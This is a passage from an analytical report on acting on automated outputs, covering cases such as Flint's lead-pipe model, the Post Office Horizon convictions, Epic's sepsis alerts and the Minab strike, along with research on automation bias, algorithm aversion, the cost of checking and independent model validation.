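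In 2018, the engineering firm AECOM took over the programme and stopped using the model. Crews had dug at 8,833 homes in 2017 and replaced hazardous lines at 6,228 of them, about 70%, according to an *MLive* news report republished by BlueConduit, the model developers' company. By mid-December 2018, crews had checked another 10,531 properties and found lead at only 1,567, 15%, according to WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning*.

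Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, calculated what a lower success rate costs. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a line and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace. If r is the share of digs that find a hazardous line, the cost per replacement is:

$5,000 + (1/r − 1) × $3,000

At 70%, this is about $6,300. At 15%, it is $22,000.

Webb and colleagues were assessing their own model. Some of the decline was also unavoidable, because crews had already replaced many of the lead lines. They eventually replaced or capped about 13,000, so fewer than 7,000 remained at the start of 2018. Even perfect targeting could have found lead lines in at most about 64% of that year's digs. Choosing addresses at random would have found them in somewhat under 30%, so the firm did worse than chance.

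The locations of the digs explain why. Crews made 1,565 excavations in the five voting precincts where the firm dug most, although the model predicted little lead in most of those precincts. They made 74 in the five precincts with the highest predictions. They did not dig in one precinct where the model predicted that 93% of digs would find lead.

The same digs also tested the model in places where it predicted little lead, and where a city following it would rarely have dug. In the five most excavated precincts, the model's predictions implied about 300 hazardous lines, but crews found about 130. The model had correctly ranked these precincts as poor places to dig, but its probabilities were too high. One would expect this from a model trained largely on homes chosen because they probably had lead, although the firm's choice of homes within each precinct may also have contributed.

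After a lawsuit, the city agreed to return to the model in 2019, and the success rate rose back to about 70%. This recovery is good evidence that the rate had fallen because the city stopped using the model, and not just because there were fewer lead pipes left to find.

Residents had reasons to distrust the model. WaterWorld reported that some saw crews replace their neighbours' pipes but leave their own in the ground. According to Michigan Public (2019), Mayor Karen Weaver wanted the city to check every line after crews had exposed only small sections of some pipes and wrongly identified the whole pipe as copper. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's developers, supported this but argued that the model could still help the city use its resources efficiently.

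The city eventually checked almost every line. Crews removed the last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, after an effort that cost about $140 million, according to the State of Michigan's *Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon Mark Milestone, Completed Lead Service Line Replacement in Flint* (2026). The $22,000 per replacement therefore overstates the money wasted in 2018, because the city would have had to dig at most of those addresses anyway. The delay did more harm, since families with lead pipes had to wait while crews dug up copper ones.

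## Does the same problem arise in courts, hospitals and military targeting?

Families in Flint were drinking the water but could not see why crews dug at one house and skipped the next. Courts, hospitals and armed forces also act on computer outputs while other people bear the risk. British courts convicted hundreds of people on evidence from faulty accounting software, and American hospitals adopted an alert that missed most cases of the illness it was meant to predict. Unchecked outputs may also have contributed to a US missile strike on a school in Iran, but no official findings on the cause are public.

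### Horizon: a shortfall treated as proof

The Post Office, a state-owned British company, introduced the Horizon accounting system in its branches in the late 1990s. Horizon was ordinary software, not a predictive model. It recorded transactions and calculated how much cash each branch should hold.

Suppose a branch starts the day with £5,000, and customers deposit £2,000 and withdraw £3,000. It should finish with £4,000. If a fault records one £500 deposit twice, the system calculates that the branch should have £4,500 and reports a shortfall of £500. The branch manager can count the cash again, but she will get £4,000 every time. To find the cause, she may need internal system records held by Fujitsu, the company that built and ran Horizon.

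The Post Office treated such shortfalls as debts and often as evidence of crime. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes the double edged sword of justice* (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 branch managers of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 using Horizon evidence. The Post Office, which claimed to have lost the money, investigated and prosecuted most of these cases itself.

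The rise in convictions was a good reason to test whether the missing money had ever existed. There were only 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The average then rose from about eight a year to more than 50. This did not prove that the software was faulty, because a more accurate accounting system would also expose more real thefts.

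The Post Office and Fujitsu could have run that test. A public inquiry concluded in 2025 that some senior Post Office staff knew the version of Horizon used until 2010 could make errors, and that the organisation had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*.

Some branch managers covered shortfalls with their own money, or pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. Each payment or plea seemed to confirm that Horizon was right. As with the airline's replaced valves, acting on the output created records that could not show whether the output was correct. The High Court did not rule until December 2019, about 20 years after the national rollout, that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls.

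### The presumption that computers work

The law made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a 1984 act barred criminal courts from accepting a statement produced by a computer as evidence unless somebody showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing this rule. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

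This requirement is harder for a defendant to meet than it appears, because evidence of a fault is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out. Branch managers had neither that access nor the forensic accounting skills to find the faults, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. A branch manager who could only deny taking the money was therefore disputing a figure that the court presumed to be right.

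The older rule might not have protected her either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that a witness familiar with a computer could vouch for it without being an expert, and the Post Office could probably have found such a witness.

Some lawyers therefore think the main failure was in disclosure. If the Post Office had told defendants what it knew about Horizon's errors, they could have rebutted the presumption under the existing law. The Court of Appeal's ruling in April 2021 supports this view, because it quashed 39 convictions largely over the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose evidence. But disclosure helps only when the prosecutor knows about a fault. If nobody has tested the software, there may be nothing to disclose, and the presumption gives the prosecutor little reason to test it.

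### Reform by late 2026

In early 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption that computers work correctly. It wanted any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection. The reform would not cover text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, because prosecutors use them in so many cases that proving each device reliable could slow the courts. This boundary was drawn partly for convenience, since a breathalyser also calculates its result.

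On 10 March 2026, the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish the presumption. The amendment, as given in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the branch managers, cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Arbuthnot said that criminal justice in these countries had not "ground to a halt".

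Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister intended to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Baroness Chakrabarti, who had proposed the amendment, withdrew it.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, then considered something narrower. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* included, under Part 20 on hearsay, rules to "encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility" when evidence comes from a computer. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, left Part 20 unchanged.

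Rules of this kind may also have limits. According to its *12 June 2026 minutes*, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The presumption about computers is also common law. If the same reasoning applies, new rules could make the presumption easier to challenge but not abolish it. The presumption still appeared to be in force in early December 2026.

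### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that uses those records to give each patient a score for sepsis risk from 0 to 100. When a score passes the hospital's threshold, staff receive an alert. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

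Researchers often measure such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63. With a threshold in the range that Epic recommended, the results were:

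| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | About 6,130 | About 29,770 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. An alert could have most helped the sepsis patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, but the model flagged only 183 of them.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the developer's figures had been higher. The first version used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score could rise because of the doctor's own decision, and the alert could be accurate without telling the doctor anything new. Epic had also compared the scores with nonclinical records of who had sepsis, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals.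 *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside tests.

Unlike the branch managers, hospitals could have tested the sepsis models before sending any alerts, because they had the records to compare past scores with later diagnoses. But Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt these models without testing them on their own patients. Testing takes staff and time, and a supplier's good figures can make it look unnecessary.

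### The newer sepsis model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, this time consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

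Most of the new model's alerts are still false because, as with the airline's alerts, the problem is rare. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. At Michigan, 10,000 visits would include about 410 patients with sepsis, and the model would flag about 246 of them along with about 1,630 others.

Staff also receive repeated alerts about the same patient. They would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. If a nurse spends two minutes at the bedside for each alert, that is 42 to 70 minutes per case found, which is probably worthwhile. Giving antibiotics after every alert would be much harder to justify.

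The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour of care, because the model's scores are unreliable during that hour if there is no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% to 54% of cases.

A hospital cannot safely copy another's settings. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. If the first hospital used a threshold of 37, it would miss many more cases.

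Even after a patient has gone home, nobody can be certain whether an alert was right. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so it left out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later made the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model came into use, which suggests this effect was small. They did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

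### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). More than 120 children were killed, according to press reports. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system that includes AI, made by the software company Palantir.

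Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the Iranian school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Erfan (2026) relayed these claims in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that goes too far because the Pentagon had published no findings and the officials named several causes. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) also mentions ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

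The US military began investigating the strike in March and interviewed service members involved, but it had not released the results by July, when The Jerusalem Post published *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek reported that they were still unpublished on 26 November. The UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but that finding concerns responsibility for the attack and does not establish what part the software played.

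The press reports fit several explanations. An old record may have listed the site as military, in which case analysts without AI could have made the same mistake. Analysts may have skipped comparing the site with recent images because they assumed that a recommended target had already passed that check. Or the software may have combined accurate information incorrectly. The remedy would differ in each case, and investigators would need to know what Maven displayed, how old the images were and what the people who approved the strike had checked.

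David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, the target may still have gone unchecked. A person can approve a recommendation because of automation bias or because there is no time to do anything else. According to Newsweek, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average is not the time spent on each target, since many people worked at once and may have prepared some targets in advance.

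US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The AI check is independent only if it uses separate evidence, such as a new satellite image.

### Who is harmed, and can they object?

| | Who bears the harm | Can they contest the output beforehand? | Can anyone reverse the error? |
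|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Mainly the firm and its clients | The firm can, but clients rarely see it | Largely, with money |
| Maintenance | The operator, and sometimes passengers or the public | The operator can, but the others cannot | Wasted work costs only money, but injuries and deaths may be permanent |
| Horizon | Branch managers | In law, but rarely in practice | Partly |
| Sepsis alerts | Patients | They rarely know the score, but staff can overrule it | Only if staff notice in time |
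| Military targeting | People at the target | No | No |

An organisation has less reason to check an output when somebody else pays for the errors. The water company's 5% threshold for a £2,500 inspection assumed that it would bear the full £50,000 cost of a failure. If it bore only £10,000 and its customers bore the rest, it would save money by waiting until the risk reached 25%. The Post Office's incentives were worse, because it collected money from branch managers when Horizon wrongly reported a shortfall.

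The person at risk may also have the best evidence that an output is wrong. A branch manager knew how much cash she had counted, and anyone living near the school in Minab could have said what the building was. Letting people contest an output is fair, and it is also a way to check the output. But they have to know about the output in time and be able to examine the evidence behind it. In the Lords debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a computer fault could make their case "without having proper access to the system", according to Parallel Parliament. Civilians at a target cannot be warned and asked, so the armed forces have to look for the evidence themselves before they strike.

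Compensation and appeals can repair some of the damage, but they cannot give people back the years they spent in prison or in debt. Parliament quashed Horizon convictions in bulk on 24 May 2024, and the Post Office later reported that more than £1.2 billion had gone to 9,100 people. Some people died before their names were cleared. In March 2026, Lord Beamish told the House of Lords about the first appeal over Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program that also had faults. The woman convicted had already died, her elderly husband was still waiting for a decision, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

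## How do people treat outputs they cannot check?

People follow wrong automated outputs, sometimes with contrary evidence in front of them, and they also abandon good systems after seeing them fail. These two mistakes need different remedies, and measures against one can make the other worse.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias leads people to follow a wrong output despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission).

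In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka writes that 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always accurate.

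The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong prompts on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong prompts. One student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

The aid still improved their overall performance. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the other students. With the aid, they got about 11 more right among the 88 events on which it was correct, and about six fewer among the 12 on which it failed. At those rates, the aid would have lowered their score only if it had failed on more than about 20% of events. But the score counts every event equally, and a single wrong response in a real cockpit can matter more than ten right ones.

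The students followed the aid even though they did not think it was perfect. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as something people do rather than a feeling of trust. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts. People also tend to work less hard when they share a task, even with a computer.

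Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a simulated flight. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone would not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming evidence that had not been there. Staff may therefore sincerely give the wrong answer when a manager asks whether they checked an output.

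Adding a second person may not do much to prevent errors caused by relying on automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made errors of commission (following a wrong prompt) and errors of omission (missing a problem the system did not flag) as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced only errors of commission. One likely reason is that trained people learn to question the prompts they see, which doesn't help when no prompt appears.

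### Abandoning a good algorithm

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm in favour of a less accurate person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on it. In the first, 361 people used details from real applications to forecast how well business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. All of them then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts for ten more students or on their own.

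The model's forecasts were off by an average of 22 percentiles and the participants' by 27, yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same happened when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where the model's errors were about half as large as theirs. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but their confidence in themselves changed little after they saw their own larger errors.

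The participants were mainly students and online workers with a few dollars at stake, and they had to choose a single forecaster for all cases. People may be more flexible if they have other options. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

These results are compatible with automation bias. In the 2015 experiments, people saw the true result after every forecast, so every mistake was obvious. When outcomes are late or hidden, people see fewer mistakes that could discourage them from using a model. They may also see only one kind of outcome, as when a maintenance crew sees the false alarms but not the failures that early replacement prevented. Rejecting a useful model can be expensive, as in Flint, where crews dug up far more copper pipes after the city stopped using its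 model.

### Professionals who use AI

Recent experiments have tested professionals on realistic work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares the results of several, including one that Dell'Acqua and colleagues published in 2026. They gave consultants a business problem that looked ordinary but that they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly:

| Help available | Correct answers | Average time |
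|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The consultants who had received guidance on using the AI were the fastest and the least accurate. Lijo calculates that using the AI on this problem was worthwhile only if someone could later find and correct a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. On tasks that suited GPT-4, however, consultants who used it were 25% faster and produced work of at least 30% higher quality. The AI was therefore valuable to consultants who could tell whether a task suited it.

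People may also misjudge whether AI is helping them. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks, with early-2025 AI tools allowed on a random selection. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, and their estimates of its effect on their speed were off by about 40 percentage points. In a follow-up late that year, nine returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, but the sample was small and METR warned that it might be unrepresentative.

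People sometimes take longer over a decision when they use AI. Goh and colleagues (2025), also cited by Lijo, found that physicians with AI spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning.

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, studied 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each answered three increasingly difficult questions about a simulated factory. About half used a dashboard of charts and filters, and the others asked an assistant built on GPT-4o, which drew on the same machine signals, alarms and maintenance records:

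| Task | Accuracy with assistant | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with assistant | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

The assistant was clearly faster than the dashboard only on the easiest task, and neither was reliably more accurate overall. Managers reported less mental effort with the assistant, although this advantage shrank as the tasks became harder. The hardest task still felt easier with the assistant, but the answers were no better. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard helps with difficult questions because it shows several pieces of evidence at once.

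The managers said they were about equally willing to act on information from the assistant alone or the dashboard alone. They said they would be more willing to rely on the assistant than on the dashboard if they could first verify the information with another tool, but the study did not observe whether anyone would actually do so. All the managers did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain part of the pattern.

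### When do overrides improve results?

Many companies let managers override their algorithms. At the online retailer Zalando, for example, algorithms price most products but managers can change the prices, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, tested whether a retailer of car spare parts profited from letting merchants override its data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products in their growth stage but reduced it for mature and declining ones.

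A mature product has a long sales history for an algorithm to learn from. With a newer product, a retailer's buyer may have heard something from a supplier or customer that is not yet in the data. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that the retailer could let its buyers choose which products to stock and let the algorithm divide them among the stores.

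*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* reports a similar result from a field experiment with a model that imitates how salespeople set prices. In most cases the model's prices led to higher profits than the salespeople's, partly because the model was more consistent. Salespeople did better than the model with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. If such a model can outperform salespeople, they must lose some profit by applying their own knowledge inconsistently.

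Managers may also use their freedom in unexpected ways. In *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, pharmacy managers who had gained the right to set prices did not use it for two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive.

These experiments took place in retail and sales, so their percentages do not apply to securities trading or aircraft maintenance. But they suggest asking whether the person overriding a model knows something relevant that is missing from its data. A mechanic who has found a loose sensor has such knowledge, while a portfolio manager who only feels uneasy about a forecast probably doesn't.

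### The cost of checking

People often skip checks they could make, and this can be sensible. Checking is worthwhile when the expected loss from an error exceeds the effort of looking for it. The water company based its 5% threshold on this reasoning. The Citigroup trader faced the same trade-off between reading 711 pop-up warnings and overriding them with one click.

Lijo's October 2026 paper applies this idea to a worker who checks AI-written drafts. Suppose a draft contains at most one serious error, which takes five minutes to find on average. Fixing it takes ten minutes, but if the worker misses it, dealing with the consequences takes 600 minutes. The chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/5), so each extra minute of checking adds less to that chance than the one before.

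The worker should stop when another minute would cost more than it is expected to save. This happens when the probability that the draft still contains an error the worker has not found falls to:

average time to find an error ÷ (cost if it escapes − cost of fixing it) = 5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85%

The AI's error rate does not appear in this formula. It affects how long the worker needs to check to reach 0.85%, but not the stopping point:

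| Drafts that contain an error | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the worker spends over 11 fewer minutes checking each draft, but just as many errors go uncaught. That number falls only once the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, when the worker no longer has a reason to check.

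This assumes the worker knows the error rate. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the worker believes only 1% do. The worker then checks for less than a minute, and about 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. This appears to save 12 minutes per draft, but it loses about 34 minutes overall once the consequences of the extra errors are included. Excessive distrust wastes less time in this model. A worker who thinks errors are ten times as common as they are loses about seven minutes per draft.

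The model's exact figures depend on its assumptions. If the worker stops checking after finding an error, the share of drafts where an error escapes rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% when the AI's error rate is 30% to 0.84% when it is 2%. Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer instead of people. When 30% of drafts contained an error but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft. Errors remained in 22.5% of the final versions, compared with none when it had the true rate.

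General trust may be a poor guide to how much people check. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users and found no detectable link between how much they trusted a chatbot and how much they said they double-checked its information. About two-thirds said they double-checked information before acting on it. But most respondents were students, and the pilots' false memories are a reason to doubt people's reports of their own checking.

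### Colleagues' habits

Staff can also learn from each other not to check. Biswas (2026) explored this with a computer simulation of 400 workers in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*. In each round, each worker did a task alone, accepted an AI's answer unchecked, or verified it. In the main tests, the tasks were hard and the AI was often wrong.

When the workers only shared their experience of the AI's accuracy, their opinions became more alike, but they did not rely on the AI more overall. Biswas then made accepting an answer unchecked more attractive to workers who saw colleagues doing it. Workers verified an answer on 29% of tasks when this influence was zero and on 0.2% at its strongest setting.

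Biswas also tested remedies in a case where workers chose to verify only 4% of the time. Making verification easier raised the rate to just 12%, because colleagues' habits still encouraged workers to skip verification. Making colleagues' checks highly visible and influential raised the rate to nearly 100%.

The simulation shows that the influence of colleagues could nearly eliminate checking even if neither the AI nor the workers' abilities became worse. The decline in the simulation was gradual, which would make it hard for a manager to notice. Biswas built this influence into the simulation's rules, so the result does not show that real offices behave this way.

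### Do explanations help?

A manager who cannot check an output may ask for an explanation instead, but an explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. Pyae cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations could increase reliance on incorrect recommendations, and another by Bussone and colleagues in which fuller explanations of clinical advice could increase both trust and over-reliance.

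*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people followed correct AI advice and rejected incorrect advice. Explanations and other interventions had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. The studies provide little evidence about experienced professionals because 20 of the 22 used novices.

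Lijo's model suggests why the results vary. An explanation reduces missed errors if it helps the worker find them faster. If the average time to find an error fell from five minutes to two and a half, the share of drafts sent out with an error would fall from 0.85% to 0.42%. With an AI error rate of 10%, the best checking time would also fall, from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. An explanation that only makes the worker more confident increases missed errors because the worker stops checking too soon.

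If a maintenance system reports only that a bearing "shows signs of advanced wear", the engineer has what sounds like a reason but no evidence to check. A chart of the bearing's vibration beside last month's readings lets the engineer see within seconds whether anything has changed and whether the sensor might have come loose. Figliè and colleagues similarly recommend combining an assistant with charts and evidence that people can verify.

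In Biswas's simulation, by contrast, colleagues' habits largely cancelled the benefit of easier checking. The two models rest on different assumptions about what motivates people, and neither has been tested against data on how often professionals check their work.

### Who gets the blame?

Lijo's calculation includes all the time lost to an escaped error, but the person checking may lose only part of it. If the worker loses 60 of the 600 minutes and other people lose the rest, the worker's own stopping point is an error rate of 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. A worker whose AI makes errors in 10% of drafts then has no personal reason to check any of them.

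Fear of blame can also discourage people from overriding an alert when they should. Suppose an alert gives an aircraft valve a 15% chance of failing, but an engineer finds that a faulty sensor inflated the estimate and the true risk is 3%. Replacing the valve costs €10,000, and a failure costs €200,000. Leaving the valve in place therefore has an expected cost of €6,000 (3% of €200,000), so overriding the alert saves the airline €4,000 on average. But if the valve fails, the engineer will appear to have overruled a correct alert, and if it keeps working, probably nobody will notice the saving. The engineer therefore has a personal reason to replace the valve.

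People have other reasons to reject algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. In their own experiments, participants seemed more willing to choose a model's forecasts over someone else's than over their own. Aversion to algorithms may therefore be strongest among people whose work an algorithm could replace.

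There is little direct evidence on how often people follow a model because they fear being blamed for overriding it. The closest evidence concerns accountability in general. Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Formal approval duties may therefore achieve little if the person signing does not feel responsible for the result. A firm could give the engineer less reason to replace the valve by judging overrides, including those that turn out badly, on what people knew at the time.

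## Which checks can a firm make, and what do regulators ask for?

An engineer deciding whether to replace a valve has little time to check an alert and a personal reason to follow it. The firm can do much of the checking earlier and assign it to someone who did not build the model and gains nothing from its approval. Banks call this independent validation.

### How independent validation works

Suppose the airline in the earlier examples asks an engineer from another department to validate its valve model. She starts with the method, asking why hot air should indicate a torn seal, whether the training data include aircraft that fly in hot, dusty places, and what the program does when a sensor stops reporting. US bank regulators describe this step in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* as a review of a model's design, assumptions and data. If a model's theory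 is hard to assess, reviewers can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.

She then compares the model's forecasts with outcomes, using records the developers never saw. Suppose the model gave a 5% risk of failure to each of 400 valves the airline left in place, and 35 of them failed. If the estimates were right and the failures independent, she would expect 20 failures, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. Thirty-five is far too many to attribute to chance. But the model may still rank the valves correctly, so she could approve it on condition that the developers raise its probabilities.

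Her records must come from a period when nobody acted on the forecasts, because once a valve is replaced early, nobody can tell whether it would have failed. Someone reviewing a trading strategy needs a list of every backtest to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio.

A model that passes can become inaccurate later if the equipment, the market or the data change, which engineers call drift. Failures take months to accumulate, so firms also monitor the model's scores. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each band of scores with the share at the time of validation:

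PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 80% of valves had low scores at validation, 15% had medium scores and 5% had high ones. A year later, the shares are 70%, 20% and 10%. The three terms are 0.013, 0.014 and 0.035, so the index is about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 means no significant change, yet the share of valves with high scores has doubled. An engineer has to find out whether the valves are wearing out faster or a new batch of sensors reads too high, because the index cannot distinguish between the two.

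Periodic reviews rely on a model staying the same between reviews. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that this assumption fails for systems that keep retraining. They imagine a hedge fund whose trading signal retrains every month and depends on a supplier's language model. If the supplier updates the language model, the fund's returns can change even though nothing in the system has broken.

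Aldridge and Krawciw also looked at 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings, and found that only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it. They report that 88% of finance professionals in a LinkedIn poll said they had no working framework for governing AI agents, but this evidence is weaker because respondents chose to take part.

Reviewers also need the power to reject a model. US regulators use the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get the model changed. JPMorgan's reviewers lacked some of these qualities in 2012, when they approved a value-at-risk model under pressure from an office that had exceeded its risk limit.

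The US guidance still allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, and suggests restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. This exception is sensible when an old model has stopped working, but a team that has just exceeded its limit may also consider its need urgent.

### Rival models and simpler models

A reviewer can build a second model for the same task and study the cases where the two models disagree. If the airline's model gives a valve a 1% risk of failure and the second model gives it 15%, the airline will probably learn more from inspecting that valve than from inspecting one on which the models agree.

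Agreement is reassuring only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 faults. If their misses are independent, about four faults will go undetected by both. If both models learned from the same flawed records, they might miss 15 of the same faults, and those 15 would go undetected.

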